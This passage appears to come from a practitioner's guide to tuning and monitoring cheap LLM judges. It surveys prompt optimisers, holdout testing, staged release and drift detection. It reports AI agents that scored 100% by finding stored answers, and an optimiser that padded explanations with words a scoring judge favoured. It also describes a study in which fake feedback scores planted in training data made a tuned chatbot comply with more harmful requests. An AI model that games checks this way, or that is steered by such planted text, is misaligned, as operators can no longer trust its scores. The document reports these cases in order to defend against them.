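5. The cheap judge tries the revised prompt on the same three replies. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the revision. If it does, the revision joins the pool and the judge runs it on the whole selection set.
6. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget of judgments, then returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

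The shop's judge is right 85% of the time, so it would judge three random replies all correctly 61% of the time, leaving nothing to improve. The shop should therefore put extra disagreements in the feedback set. The selection set should look more like ordinary traffic, or GEPA may choose a prompt that fixes the disagreements but makes the judge wrong on replies it had judged correctly.

The source of the labels matters too. If the shop used the auditor's verdicts without checking them, a random draw of three of its 36 disagreements would have a 43% chance of including at least one of the auditor's 6 errors. GEPA would then reward some revisions for copying the mistakes, and a selection set labelled by the auditor would not expose this.

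GEPA's standard prompt requires the rewriting model to include all "niche and domain specific factual information" from the examples, as well as any strategy that would work more widely. For the shop, this could add useful details of the refund policy, but it also makes the model more likely to copy in individual cases. The main safeguard against this is scoring the rewritten prompt on the selection set.

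The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how GEPA picks the next prompt to revise. Suppose prompt A is right on 86 of 100 selection replies and prompt B on 84, but B gets some refund replies right that A gets wrong. GEPA keeps both and picks each in proportion to the number of replies on which no other prompt does better, so it would choose A and B about equally often. Always revising the best prompt would abandon B and its gains on refunds. GEPA does drop a prompt that is never better than A and sometimes worse. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's approach raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

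Across six tasks, including mathematics and questions that required several documents, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2 and that of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9. It also did better than MIPROv2, an optimiser that adds worked examples as well as instructions, and GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter. None of the tasks involved judging another model's work.

GEPA called the rewriting model only 17 to 92 times per run, while the runs that tuned Qwen3 8B tried prompts roughly 1,800 to 7,000 times. An operator could therefore afford an expensive model for the rewriting, but may not need one. Prompts tuned entirely with Qwen3 8B and then used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini raised its average by 9 points.

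Agrawal and colleagues also used the search to find prompt additions that make a model perform worse. Adding a few pieces of trivia, such as that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics exam from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. A harmless-looking addition to a judge's prompt can therefore ruin the judge's output.

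Small judges may gain less from this sort of tuning. Darshan and Divekar used an optimiser called TextGrad, with a much larger Qwen model rewriting the prompts of their Qwen3-8B judge. In 6 of 10 set-ups, no revision beat the original prompt. The best result came from tuning one quality at a time, which raised the correlation with experts from 0.274 to 0.305. When the larger model had to give advice on all four qualities together, the advice became generic, and another model's average rating of how specific it was fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. With the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge and V4 Pro as the rewriter, all five set-ups improved, and tuning one quality at a time raised the correlation from 0.287 to 0.403.

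Their results also show why an optimiser shouldn't accept every revision. When it accepted all of them in one set-up, the correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.184 in seven rounds. In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro used GEPA to rewrite the prompts of four models that classify sentences from German constitutional court decisions. The researchers used 20% of the labelled items for feedback and 20% for selection, and kept 60% for the final test.

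### Correcting wrong reasons as well as wrong verdicts

A right verdict reached for the wrong reason can lead to errors later. If the shop's judge fails a reply that promises a late refund, but only because the tone is too casual, the judge will pass a more formal reply that makes the same promise.

Netflix tunes its judges to fix such errors. In tests, the company showed members short explanations of why it had recommended a title, usually comparing the title with something they had watched. A model wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week, and other models judged them before anyone saw them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix built and maintained the judges.

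Netflix uses three judges, one for each criterion an explanation must meet, but has not published the criteria or named the models. Each judge returns a pass or fail with a reason. Tuning changes only the rubric, which starts as the guidelines for human raters. People, rather than a stronger model, supplied the reference labels, about 900 at the start, and wrote down a reason for every fail. About 54% of the labelled explanations failed, a much higher share than in normal output, because tuning relies heavily on bad examples.

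The method, called Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning, repeats the following steps:

1. The judge applies the current rubric to a training set and a validation set.
2. The software scores the rubric on the validation set and saves it if it is the best so far. If every measure is good enough, tuning stops.
3. The software collects the explanations on which the judge and the human raters gave different verdicts.
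4. Where both gave a fail, a second model compares the judge's reason with the human one. If the reasons differ, the explanation joins the collection.
5. A third model, called the reflector, reads the rubric and the collected errors and writes a new rubric.

After a set number of rounds, the software returns the best rubric it has saved, which may not be the last one. It scores each rubric with this formula:

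score = 3 × share of bad explanations rejected + share of good explanations passed + share of bad explanations rejected for the right reason

A rubric that rejects an extra 1% of bad explanations for the right reason can also reject an extra 4% of good ones without scoring lower. Netflix can accept this trade-off because a rejected explanation goes back to the model that wrote it, which gets up to three more attempts. The judge's reason serves as the instruction for the next attempt, so a wrong reason could lead the model to fix the wrong thing.

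The method depends on the second model's ability to compare reasons. Human raters checked 300 pairs and agreed with it 98.6% of the time. That is encouraging, but the model is from the same family as the judges and may overlook some of the same things.

Kong and colleagues compared this method with an otherwise identical one that learned only from wrong verdicts. They ran both eight times on each criterion, dividing the data differently each time. On the first criterion, learning from reasons helped the judge reject more bad explanations but also made it reject more good ones. On the second, the original rubric already scored close to the maximum, and the two methods did equally well. The difference was clearest on the third, where learning from verdicts alone made the judge miss more bad explanations in every round, so the software kept what was essentially the original rubric. Learning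 from reasons improved all three measures on that criterion. This is good evidence for collecting reasons, but it covers only three criteria at one company, and the researchers did not compare their method with GEPA.

Netflix then tested the system for five weeks with tens of millions of members. Each week, people rated about 300 explanations, including some that the judges had passed on the first attempt, some they had passed after revision and some they had ultimately rejected. The sample favored newer titles because the judges were more likely to struggle with them. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict became its label. Netflix also added these labels to the data for future tuning.

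On each metric, the company required a judge to score no more than two standard deviations (a measure of spread) below the human raters' average. If three raters caught 90%, 94% and 98% of the bad explanations, the average would be 94% and the standard deviation 4 points, so the judge would have to catch at least 86%. The judges met this standard every week of the test, so re-tuning, the automatic response to a failing judge, remains untried in live use.

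The live test also can't show whether tuning made the judges more accurate, because it compared members who saw explanations with members who saw none. It found small increases in viewing.

The weekly ratings revealed faults that didn't show up in the overall measures. For example, some explanations compared two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When a fault like this recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for human raters and then re-tune the judges to match.

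### Leaving out labels that nobody can explain

In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) tuned judges that help Meta decide which AI-written code changes should reach human reviewers. Their labels came from real outcomes, either whether a past change had passed its tests or whether engineers had merged it into the company's code or abandoned it. Such labels take almost no effort to collect, but they can be misleading. For example, engineers may abandon a good change because someone else has already done the work.

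AutoRefine runs the judge on about 125 past changes and compares its verdicts with the outcomes. For each disagreement, Claude Opus 4.7 reads the judge's reasoning and suggests edits to the prompt. Every new reason to fail must come with a new reason to pass, so that the judge doesn't become steadily harsher. The shop could do the same by pairing its rule about forbidden promises with one that passes polite refusals when the policy requires them. A second step makes the edits within a length limit, so the prompt can't keep growing. After at most five rounds, the software picks the version that performs best on a separate set of changes.

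When the labels may be unreliable, another model, called the teacher, reviews them before tuning begins. It receives all the material the judge will receive, plus the outcome. If it can explain the outcome from that material, it writes the explanation down to help the rewriting model later. If it can't, it abstains, and the software leaves the change out of the tuning. The teacher can also correct a label, but did so for only 2 of 512 changes.

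To test the teacher, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels on 185 changes. The teacher abstained on 13 of the 24 merged changes relabelled "abandoned", but on only 16 of the 73 correctly labelled "abandoned". Among the labels it kept, the share that were wrong fell from 25% to 20%. However, it kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes relabelled "merged", so it is poor protection against labels that make bad work look good.

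Frequent abstentions can also show that the judge lacks necessary evidence. In one experiment, the judge saw a code change but not a correct solution to compare it with. The teacher abstained on 12 of 13 changes that had failed their tests and on none of the 72 that had passed. Two teams of engineers reviewed 25 failures on which the teacher had abstained, and each team missed the faults in at least 22. The faults showed up only in tests that neither the judge nor the engineers could see.

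The shop could let its auditor abstain too. When the auditor can't justify a verdict from the reply and the policy, staff should check for missing information before writing a new rule.

The strongest results came from an experiment that used test results as reliable labels instead of the teacher's judgments. The judge could also compare each change with a correct solution. On 85 new tasks, tuning raised the judge's agreement with the test results, measured by Scott's pi, from 0.36 to 0.60. The tuned judge caught 64% of the 13 failures, up from 50% (about two more), and passed 95% of the good changes, up from 89% (about four more). Changing only the pass mark for the judge's scores would have raised pi to at most 0.42, even with the best mark chosen in hindsight.

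The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model that is newer than the one suggesting the edits. The experiment shows that a better prompt can improve a capable judge, but a cheaper judge might not follow the same instructions as well.

Meta also re-tuned the judge for an agent that speeds up code, because the agent's way of working had changed. On 17 recent code changes not used in the tuning, pi rose from 0.16 to 0.51 and correct verdicts rose from 10 to 13. On 16 older changes, pi fell from 0.50 to −0.02 and correct verdicts fell from 12 to 8. The samples are very small, and the 95% interval for the gain in pi on recent changes ran from 0 to 0.74. But the results suggest that tuning fitted the judge to the agent's current work rather than making it better at judging code in general. If older kinds of item could return, as winter coats do at the shop every year, the operator should also test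 candidate prompts on some of them.

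## Testing a correction before it goes live

A revised prompt can settle the disagreements that led to it and still make the cheap judge less accurate overall. Meta's re-tuned judge, for instance, did better on recent code changes and worse on older ones. The operator therefore needs to test each correction before relying on it:

1. Set aside a holdout set before writing any corrections.
2. Run the old and new prompts on the same holdout items.
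3. Count the errors that the new prompt repairs and those it introduces.
4. Repeat the count for each important kind of item.
5. Run the new prompt on live items without using its verdicts.
6. Release it gradually, with the old prompt ready to restore.

### Keeping the test separate

No person or model that edits the prompt should see the holdout set. An operator that uses GEPA needs a holdout set in addition to the feedback and selection sets, because the highest selection score is usually partly due to luck.

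Closely related items should stay in the same set. Suppose a customer complains five times about one late refund. If two of the replies to these complaints go into the feedback set and three into the holdout set, a rule that fits only this customer will seem to work on new items.

The holdout labels should come from people or real outcomes where possible. If a correction led the judge to copy the auditor's mistakes, a test against the auditor's labels would count those mistakes as repaired errors.

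### Counting errors repaired and introduced

Suppose the shop tests its new rule forbidding promises that the policy doesn't allow. The rule corrects the verdict on 4% of replies, but on another 1% it makes the judge wrongly fail a reply that describes a genuine exception. About 4% of the judge's verdicts also change when the same prompt runs twice, and roughly half of those changes correct an error while the rest introduce one. In total, the new prompt corrects errors on 6% of replies and introduces them on 3%, so accuracy rises from 85% to 88%.

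That would mean 3,000 fewer errors a day, but a small test could easily miss the improvement. On 100 holdout replies, the typical result is 6 errors repaired and 3 introduced. McNemar's test, which the shop used to choose its auditor, depends only on those 9 changes. If each change were equally likely to be good or bad, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur in 260 of the 512 possible patterns, or 51% of the time.

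The same correction looks more convincing on larger holdout sets:

| Holdout replies | Errors repaired | Errors introduced | Chance of such a split by luck |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 6 | 3 | 51% |
| 300 | 18 | 9 | 12% |
| 500 | 30 | 15 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 0.2% |

These are typical results, and real ones vary. With 300 replies, the test would detect the improvement only about a third of the time, using the usual 5% threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference 80% of the time. If *r* is the share of items repaired and *i* the share of errors introduced, it is approximately

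7.85 × (*r* + *i* − (*r* − *i*)²) ÷ (*r* − *i*)²

For the shop, this is 7.85 × 0.0891 ÷ 0.0009, or about 780 replies. If the judge were perfectly consistent, only the 4% and 1% would remain, and about 430 replies would be enough. Testing each prompt on different replies would take about 2,000 labels per prompt, because chance differences between the two sets would add noise. Large effects can be detected with far fewer items. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a method fixes 8 of 20 items and breaks 1. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only 4% of the time.

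A correction may still be useful even if its test result could be luck. If a rule comes straight from the shop's refund policy and the test shows no sign of harm, the shop can reasonably adopt it and keep checking. It should be more sceptical of a rewording supported only by a slightly higher score. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared several prompts for a GPT-5-mini judge on the same human-labelled answers. Two of the prompts were statistically indistinguishable, with kappas that differed by at most 0.02.

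### Checking each kind of item

An overall gain can conceal a loss on some items. The shop's 300 holdout replies might divide like this:

| | Wrong with old prompt | Repaired | Introduced | Wrong with new prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad replies (60) | 27 | 16 | 1 | 12 |
| Good replies (240) | 18 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 45 | 18 | 9 | 36 |

Over a full day, the judge would catch 5,000 more bad replies but also fail 2,000 more good ones. The shop has to decide whether that is a good trade. It should also check refund replies separately, particularly those that describe real exceptions, because the new rule is most likely to make mistakes there. A random holdout set contains few refund replies, so the shop will need to label extra ones.

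*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports that adding a set of general rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small and now old model, raised its success at extracting data in a strict format from 4 of 30 cases to 22. On questions that required cited answers from supplied documents, the same rules cut its success from 26 of 30 to 9. The rules slightly improved Llama 3 8B's results on both tasks. A correction that works for one cheap judge may therefore fail when the operator changes the model.

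Even a long test can miss the kind of item that matters. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that Anthropic added to its coding assistant's prompt in April 2026 to limit how much the assistant wrote. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the line four days after release, and it now runs broad tests for each model whenever it changes this prompt.

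### Requirements that the score leaves out

A judge's prompt usually sets requirements besides accuracy, such as a fixed output format. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether automatic prompt tuning reduces compliance with such requirements. They preregistered their predictions and methods before the main runs. The optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad each tuned prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three tasks, none of which involved judging. On the two question-answering tasks, the optimisers received feedback only on whether answers were correct. The original prompts also required a particular data format, short answers and an admission when the text didn't contain the answer, and one required valid citations.

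On questions that required several documents, tuning with the three optimisers raised the share of correct answers from 19% to between 41% and 54%. But the rate of citation-rule violations also rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, so all three optimisers counted as harmful under the standard set in advance.

Han and Kim then looked for the cause. The tuned prompts led the model to reason in writing before it answered, but the experiment limited responses to 200 tokens. Between 14% and 47% of responses ended before giving an answer, and each of those counted as breaking every rule about the answer's content. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the missing answers disappeared and accuracy rose further. Violations of the rules on citations, length and admitting ignorance were then at most half a point above their original level. The model still often ignored the instruction to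 output only the formatted answer.

The results did not support the hypothesis that tuning for one score generally weakens compliance with other requirements. Han and Kim had also predicted that a simple filter could at least halve new violations while lowering accuracy by no more than one point, but that prediction failed too. One filter rejected any prompt that increased violations of any requirement, even by a single item. On the multi-document task, it rejected every tuned prompt and so lost the entire accuracy gain. In three runs, the original prompt failed the filter when tested against itself because one or two verdicts had changed by chance.

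An operator should test a judge with the output limit it will have in live use, and count missing verdicts separately from wrong ones. Otherwise, a prompt that asks for a longer critique could seem to make the judge's reasoning worse when the critique has only used up the space for the verdict. The operator should also run the old prompt twice, because a difference between the old and new prompts may be noise if it is no larger than the difference between those two runs.

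### Gains that disappear on new items

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from prompt tuning carries over to unfamiliar topics. They used GEPA to tune the prompts of an AI agent that writes reports with citations, using 24 questions for learning, another 24 for selecting prompts, and 500 for the final test. No topic appeared in more than one set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best prompt raised the score by 0.202 on the selection questions but by only 0.079 on the final test.

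The difference probably arose because GEPA chose a prompt that had scored well by chance, as it used few questions and judges whose scores varied. Nearly half of that prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but these hardly helped. When the researchers tested the prompt on all 24 training questions, half of which came from topics with answers in the prompt, the gain was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and it was no larger for the memorised topics than for the others. In two further runs, the gains on the final test were 0.130 and 0.112, so tuning did work, but the selection score exaggerated its effect each time.

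Removing the memorised material kept more than half of the gain, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. An operator should delete lines that refer to particular cases and test the shorter prompt too. *TextReg* (2026) warns that prompts crowded with narrow rules perform worse on unfamiliar inputs.

Smaller examples also show that a prompt's results on the items used to develop it may not carry over to new ones. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 12 of 17 edited prompts did better on the items used to tune them, but three of those 12 did worse on new items. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their accuracy on 120 new items differed by 8 percentage points.

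A holdout set also loses value with repeated use. If the shop tests twenty useless revisions, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, at least one will look better about 40% of the time. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of revisions tested guards against this but requires larger samples. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes revealing only whether each change passed, which keeps the detailed scores from shaping the next revision. It also notes that reuse has often done less harm in practice than the theoretical worst case. Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* recommends a fixed set of about 1,000 inputs for routine tests and 1,000 fresh ones for each release. Once someone has used an error on a holdout item to write a correction, that item belongs in the feedback set.

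### When the test itself is faulty

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) records failures from several months of running prompt optimisers, mostly for reviewing contracts and checking legal compliance. The systems all belonged to one organisation and were built on one family of models.

In one early experiment, a judge rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability, and an optimiser revised its prompt to bring the ratings closer to the reference scores. After the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, the judge's output contained no ratings, and the testing software recorded each missing rating as a 3. The judge had previously given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the human average. Mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the prompt with no rubric as the best, a mistake that only a human check caught.

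In another case of faulty labels, software that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. An AI reviewer correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the test counted this as an error, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the AI reviewer's prompt. An auditor's mistake could remove a good rule from the cheaper model's rubric in the same way.

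A model's explanations can score higher without its judgments improving. One optimiser produced instructions for a model to fill its explanations with words that the scoring judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model got no better at finding problems. An operator that tunes its judge to give the right reasons, as Netflix does, should have people read some of those reasons after tuning.

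Wahi's solution was to give ordinary software the power to block a change. Before any model reviews a proposed edit, the software checks that it:

- adds no more than one example;
- changes no more than two instructions, or five in an approved restructuring;
- doesn't tell the model to read files, search for information or run commands;
- leaves the prompt and its required output format intact.

A model called the Teacher then assesses whether the edit is clear and general. It can reject an edit that passed the software checks but can't approve one that failed. If the Teacher accepts the edit, the system applies it and reruns the training items. If the score falls, the system restores the old prompt.

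These safeguards intervened 13 times in about fifty rounds. Six of the interventions reversed edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, which shows that prompt edits need to be tested even when a model has approved them.

A set of 47 contract cases accidentally included an absurd label that treated a full stop as a serious violation, so no review of the contract itself could match it. AI agents scored 100% on the set, which showed that they had found the stored answers. Without access to those files, they scored 68%. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately as a safeguard. The shop could add a few to its holdout set, leave them out of the accuracy figures and investigate any prompt that produces the planted labels.

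### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi also describes six rounds of work on the code-quality judge. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 code repositories in the test set. A model adjusted to match the engineers' scores had labelled the other 39, so the results mostly measure agreement with another model.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
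|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a related fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the instructions produced no lasting gain. The best result came from changing the order of the output without rewording the rubric. Wahi argues that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric but must follow a fixed output order.

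The evidence that changing the output order helps is suggestive at best. Round 6 had five more exact matches than round 5. Even if it had repaired five and lost none, McNemar's test would put the probability of a split that uneven arising by chance at 6%, and any losses would make the result weaker. The error figures also favour round 6, but each comes from a single run. Chu and colleagues improved a grader substantially by rewriting its rubric, so the plateau may be specific to this judge. Changing the output order is still an easy option to test when new rules stop helping.

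Wahi's holdout sets were also small. On the largest set of cases, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is a net of two cases, which could easily be luck, though Wahi considers this result the report's only solid evidence that a gain carried over to new cases.

### Hostile text in copied examples

Customers write part of what the judge reads, and some may try to influence its verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* treats such manipulation as one of the main threats to model judges. Hostile text in a message can normally affect only the verdict on that item. If the operator copies the message into the judge's prompt as a worked example, the text can affect all 100,000 verdicts a day. The text might also mislead the auditor or the model that rewrites the prompt, and so become a new rule.

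*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fake feedback scores can make automatic prompt rewriting unsafe. The researchers used TextGrad to tune a chatbot's instructions on harmful requests, 7% of which the chatbot initially complied with. When they added text to the training requests that imitated scores from the real feedback system, compliance rose by as much as 23 points during tuning. Harmful requests without fake scores caused no increase under the same scoring method. Compliance still rose by 10 points when only a tenth of the training data contained fake scores. Clearly marking the untrusted text reduced the rise from 23 points to 7.

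The best protection is to keep customers' words out of the judge's prompt. Wahi's system requires new examples to be invented cases that illustrate a general principle, with no real names, dates or identifiers. The shop, for example, could illustrate its refund rule with an invented customer and product. The Teacher rejects any addition that repeats roughly ten or more consecutive words from a training case. Ordinary software should also make this check, since the Teacher is a model.

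The software should still mark customer messages as untrusted wherever a model reads them, and take scores and labels only from a source that customers can't write to. A person should read every change before release and look for instructions unrelated to the fault being corrected. Adding some manipulative messages to the holdout set would help show whether a new prompt has made the judge easier to influence.

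### Running both prompts, then releasing the new one

Before the new prompt takes effect, the shop can run it alongside the old one on live replies, recording its verdicts without acting on them. Engineers call this shadow mode. It shows how the prompt handles current traffic, including kinds of reply missing from the holdout set, without affecting customers.

It also allows a paired test that needs fewer labels. On pass-or-fail judgments, a new prompt can repair or introduce an error only by changing the verdict. If the shop runs both prompts on 1,000 fresh replies, about 90 verdicts will change, and people need to label only those replies. Typically, the new prompt would repair 60 errors and introduce 30. This is the same evidence that 1,000 labelled holdout replies would provide, with less than a tenth of the labelling. The labellers should not know which prompt gave which verdict. This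 test compares the two prompts but can't measure the accuracy of either, because nobody has checked the roughly 910 replies on which they agree.

The shop then uses the new prompt for a small share of live verdicts. *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's guide, suggests starting at 1% of traffic and, if nothing goes wrong, increasing to 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100%. The guide considers shadow mode excessive for minor prompt changes. But shadow mode can still be worthwhile for a cheap judge, because a thousand extra verdicts cost little and even a short new rule can change thousands of verdicts a day.

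At each stage, the shop compares the new prompt's failure rate and number of missing verdicts with the predictions from testing. In the example, the new prompt should fail about 24% of replies, up from 17%, so a rate of 40% would be a reason to stop. If staff handle every failed reply, the expected increase will give them about 7,000 more a day, which the shop has to plan for even if the correction is sound.

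The shop should be able to restore the old prompt by changing one setting. It needs to save the old text along with the model version, temperature and output limit, because the same prompt may produce different verdicts under other settings. It should also record which prompt produced each verdict. Then, if the new prompt is faulty, the shop can find the replies that were judged with it and run them again with the old one.

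## Telling what has changed: the traffic, the product or the auditor

A prompt that passed every test can still seem to fail a few months later. Suppose the shop's two models used to disagree on 12% of replies and now disagree on 15%. The cheap judge may have become less accurate, but several other events could also have caused the rise.

### Why a rise in disagreements is ambiguous

Each event in this table would raise the disagreement rate from 12% to about 15%:

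| What happened | Cheap judge fails | Auditor fails | Verdicts on the anchor set |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing yet | 17% | 20% | Unchanged |
| Refund replies rise from 2% to 18% of traffic | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall | Unchanged |
| The chatbot gets worse, and 30% of its replies are bad | 22% | 28% | Unchanged |
| An update makes the auditor fail an extra 3% of replies, all good ones | 17% | 23% | The auditor's change |
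| An update makes the cheap judge pass 3% of replies that both models used to fail | 14% | 20% | The cheap judge's change |

The second row assumes the models disagree on 30% of refund replies and just under 12% of others. The third assumes they disagree on 32% of bad replies and 7% of good ones. In both cases, neither model has changed how it judges any kind of reply.

A fall in scores is just as hard to interpret. If the auditor starts failing 23% of replies instead of 20%, the chatbot may have got worse or the auditor may have become stricter.

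Researchers use "judge drift" for more than one of these events. Kleinkop and colleagues use it for the effects of traffic drift, while Li uses it for auditor drift.

### How often models change without notice

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular company, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which an operator might expect to stay the same, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When asked, two companies declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

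In one study, researchers sent each model the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first words of a response. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests something has changed. The check costs cents a year, but only 23% of the endpoints they surveyed supplied the probabilities.

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's output. It uses short prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, because even a tiny change in the model tends to alter how often it picks each one. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently. One change matched a provider's public changelog, which showed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

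Either check can run constantly, but neither shows whether a change affects the model's judgments. New hardware might trigger an alert without changing any verdicts, so after an alert the operator should have the model judge the anchor set again.

### A test that allows constant checking

Li's monitor uses an anchor set to tell whether the auditor has changed or the product has gotten worse. Li tested it on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries of online posts, all rated by humans.

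Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the cheap judge, scored every item, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the auditor, scored about 30% of them. After every fifth item, the auditor also re-scored one of 200 anchors, chosen at random. One alarm monitored live items for a fall in quality, and another monitored the auditor's scores on the anchors for a change.

The anchor alarm treats each re-scored anchor as a small bet that the auditor has become stricter. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and then works as follows:

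1. Subtract the human score from the auditor's score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Add 1 and divide by 2 to get *g*, which also lies between 0 and 1.
2. Compare *g* with *q*, the average value of *g* when the original auditor scored the whole anchor set.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*), where *λ* is the size of the bet. The software sets *λ* before it sees the new score and keeps it small enough that wealth can't fall below zero.
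4. Sound the alarm if wealth reaches 2*R* ÷ *α*, where *R* is the number of qualities that the auditor scores and *α* is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

A second series of bets, run in parallel, uses *g* − *q* to detect an auditor that has become more lenient. The threshold includes a 2 because there are two series.

If the auditor hasn't changed, *g* equals *q* on average, so the bets are fair and wealth doesn't tend to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value to at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The operator can therefore check after every anchor without adding to the risk of a false alarm. A lower threshold would catch real changes sooner but raise more false alarms, a trade-off that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as central to monitoring.

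For the shop, a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. With a single verdict to check and an *α* of 10%, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20. The original auditor wrongly fails 3.5% of replies and wrongly passes another 3.5%, so if the anchors resemble the traffic, *q* is 0.5. With *λ* set to 1, each false fail multiplies wealth by 1.5, each false pass halves it, and each correct verdict leaves it unchanged.

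Suppose an update makes the auditor wrongly fail another 3% of replies, as in the table. If the shop re-judges 200 anchors a day, it will typically see 13 false fails and 7 false passes, and wealth will grow by about 50% a day (1.5¹³ × 0.5⁷ ≈ 1.5). The alarm would go off after about a week. With *λ* at 0.6, each false pass would reduce wealth by less, and the alarm would go off after just over three days. Li's software chooses *λ* from the earlier gaps.

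Li's experiments reused stored scores, so an unchanged auditor always gave an anchor the same score. A live auditor's verdicts vary between runs, so an operator should average several runs to set *q*.

### What the test detected

Many teams instead compare recent scores with the baseline using a z-test, a standard test for a difference between averages, and repeat it whenever a new score arrives. Each repeat adds to the risk of a false alarm. In Li's simulations of streams in which nothing had changed, this practice raised false alarms on 75% of the chatbot-answer streams and 67% of the summary streams, compared with 3% of each for the betting test.

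Li then replaced the auditor with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through each stream to imitate a silent version change. The new version was slightly more lenient, raising average scores by at most 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. The betting test detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took 500 to 550 items, including about 100 re-scored anchors. Page–Hinkley, an older method that Li calibrated to raise few false alarms, detected the same change in only 8% of the chatbot runs and 40% of the summary runs.

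The monitor never flagged the product as the cause of this change, and was very unlikely to, because the alarm on live items responds only to falling scores and the new version raised them.

A stricter auditor is a harder case, because its lower scores make the product look worse and can set off both alarms. Li attributes the change to the auditor if the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of items after the other alarm. To test this rule, Li gave the original auditor a harsher prompt. With a limit of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and 5 of 120 on summaries. With a limit of 300, the numbers fell to 10 and 0.

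In half of those runs, the product had got worse at the same time, but the rule reported only the change in the auditor. An operator who gets that result should treat the recent evidence about the product as unreliable rather than conclude that the product is fine.

### Why too few anchors blame the wrong thing

A small anchor set can lead an operator to repair a product that has not changed. Li lowered the auditor's scores by a quarter of the scale while the product stayed the same. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every fifth item, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product in none of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 5 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every twentieth item, it made this error in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

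Both alarms use the auditor's new scores. In the smaller set-up, the auditor scored about six live items for every anchor, so evidence of a worse product built up first. The anchor alarm typically needed more than 400 items to go off, compared with 120 to 140 in the larger set-up, and by then the monitor had already wrongly reported that the product was worse.

Auditing more live items can therefore make the diagnosis worse unless the operator also checks more anchors. With the harsher prompt and the same 200 anchors, auditing 30% of live items instead of 10% increased wrongful blame from 7% of runs to 33%. Li's larger set-up re-scored two anchors for every three live items it audited. At that ratio, the shop's 300 random audits a day would require 200 anchor verdicts.

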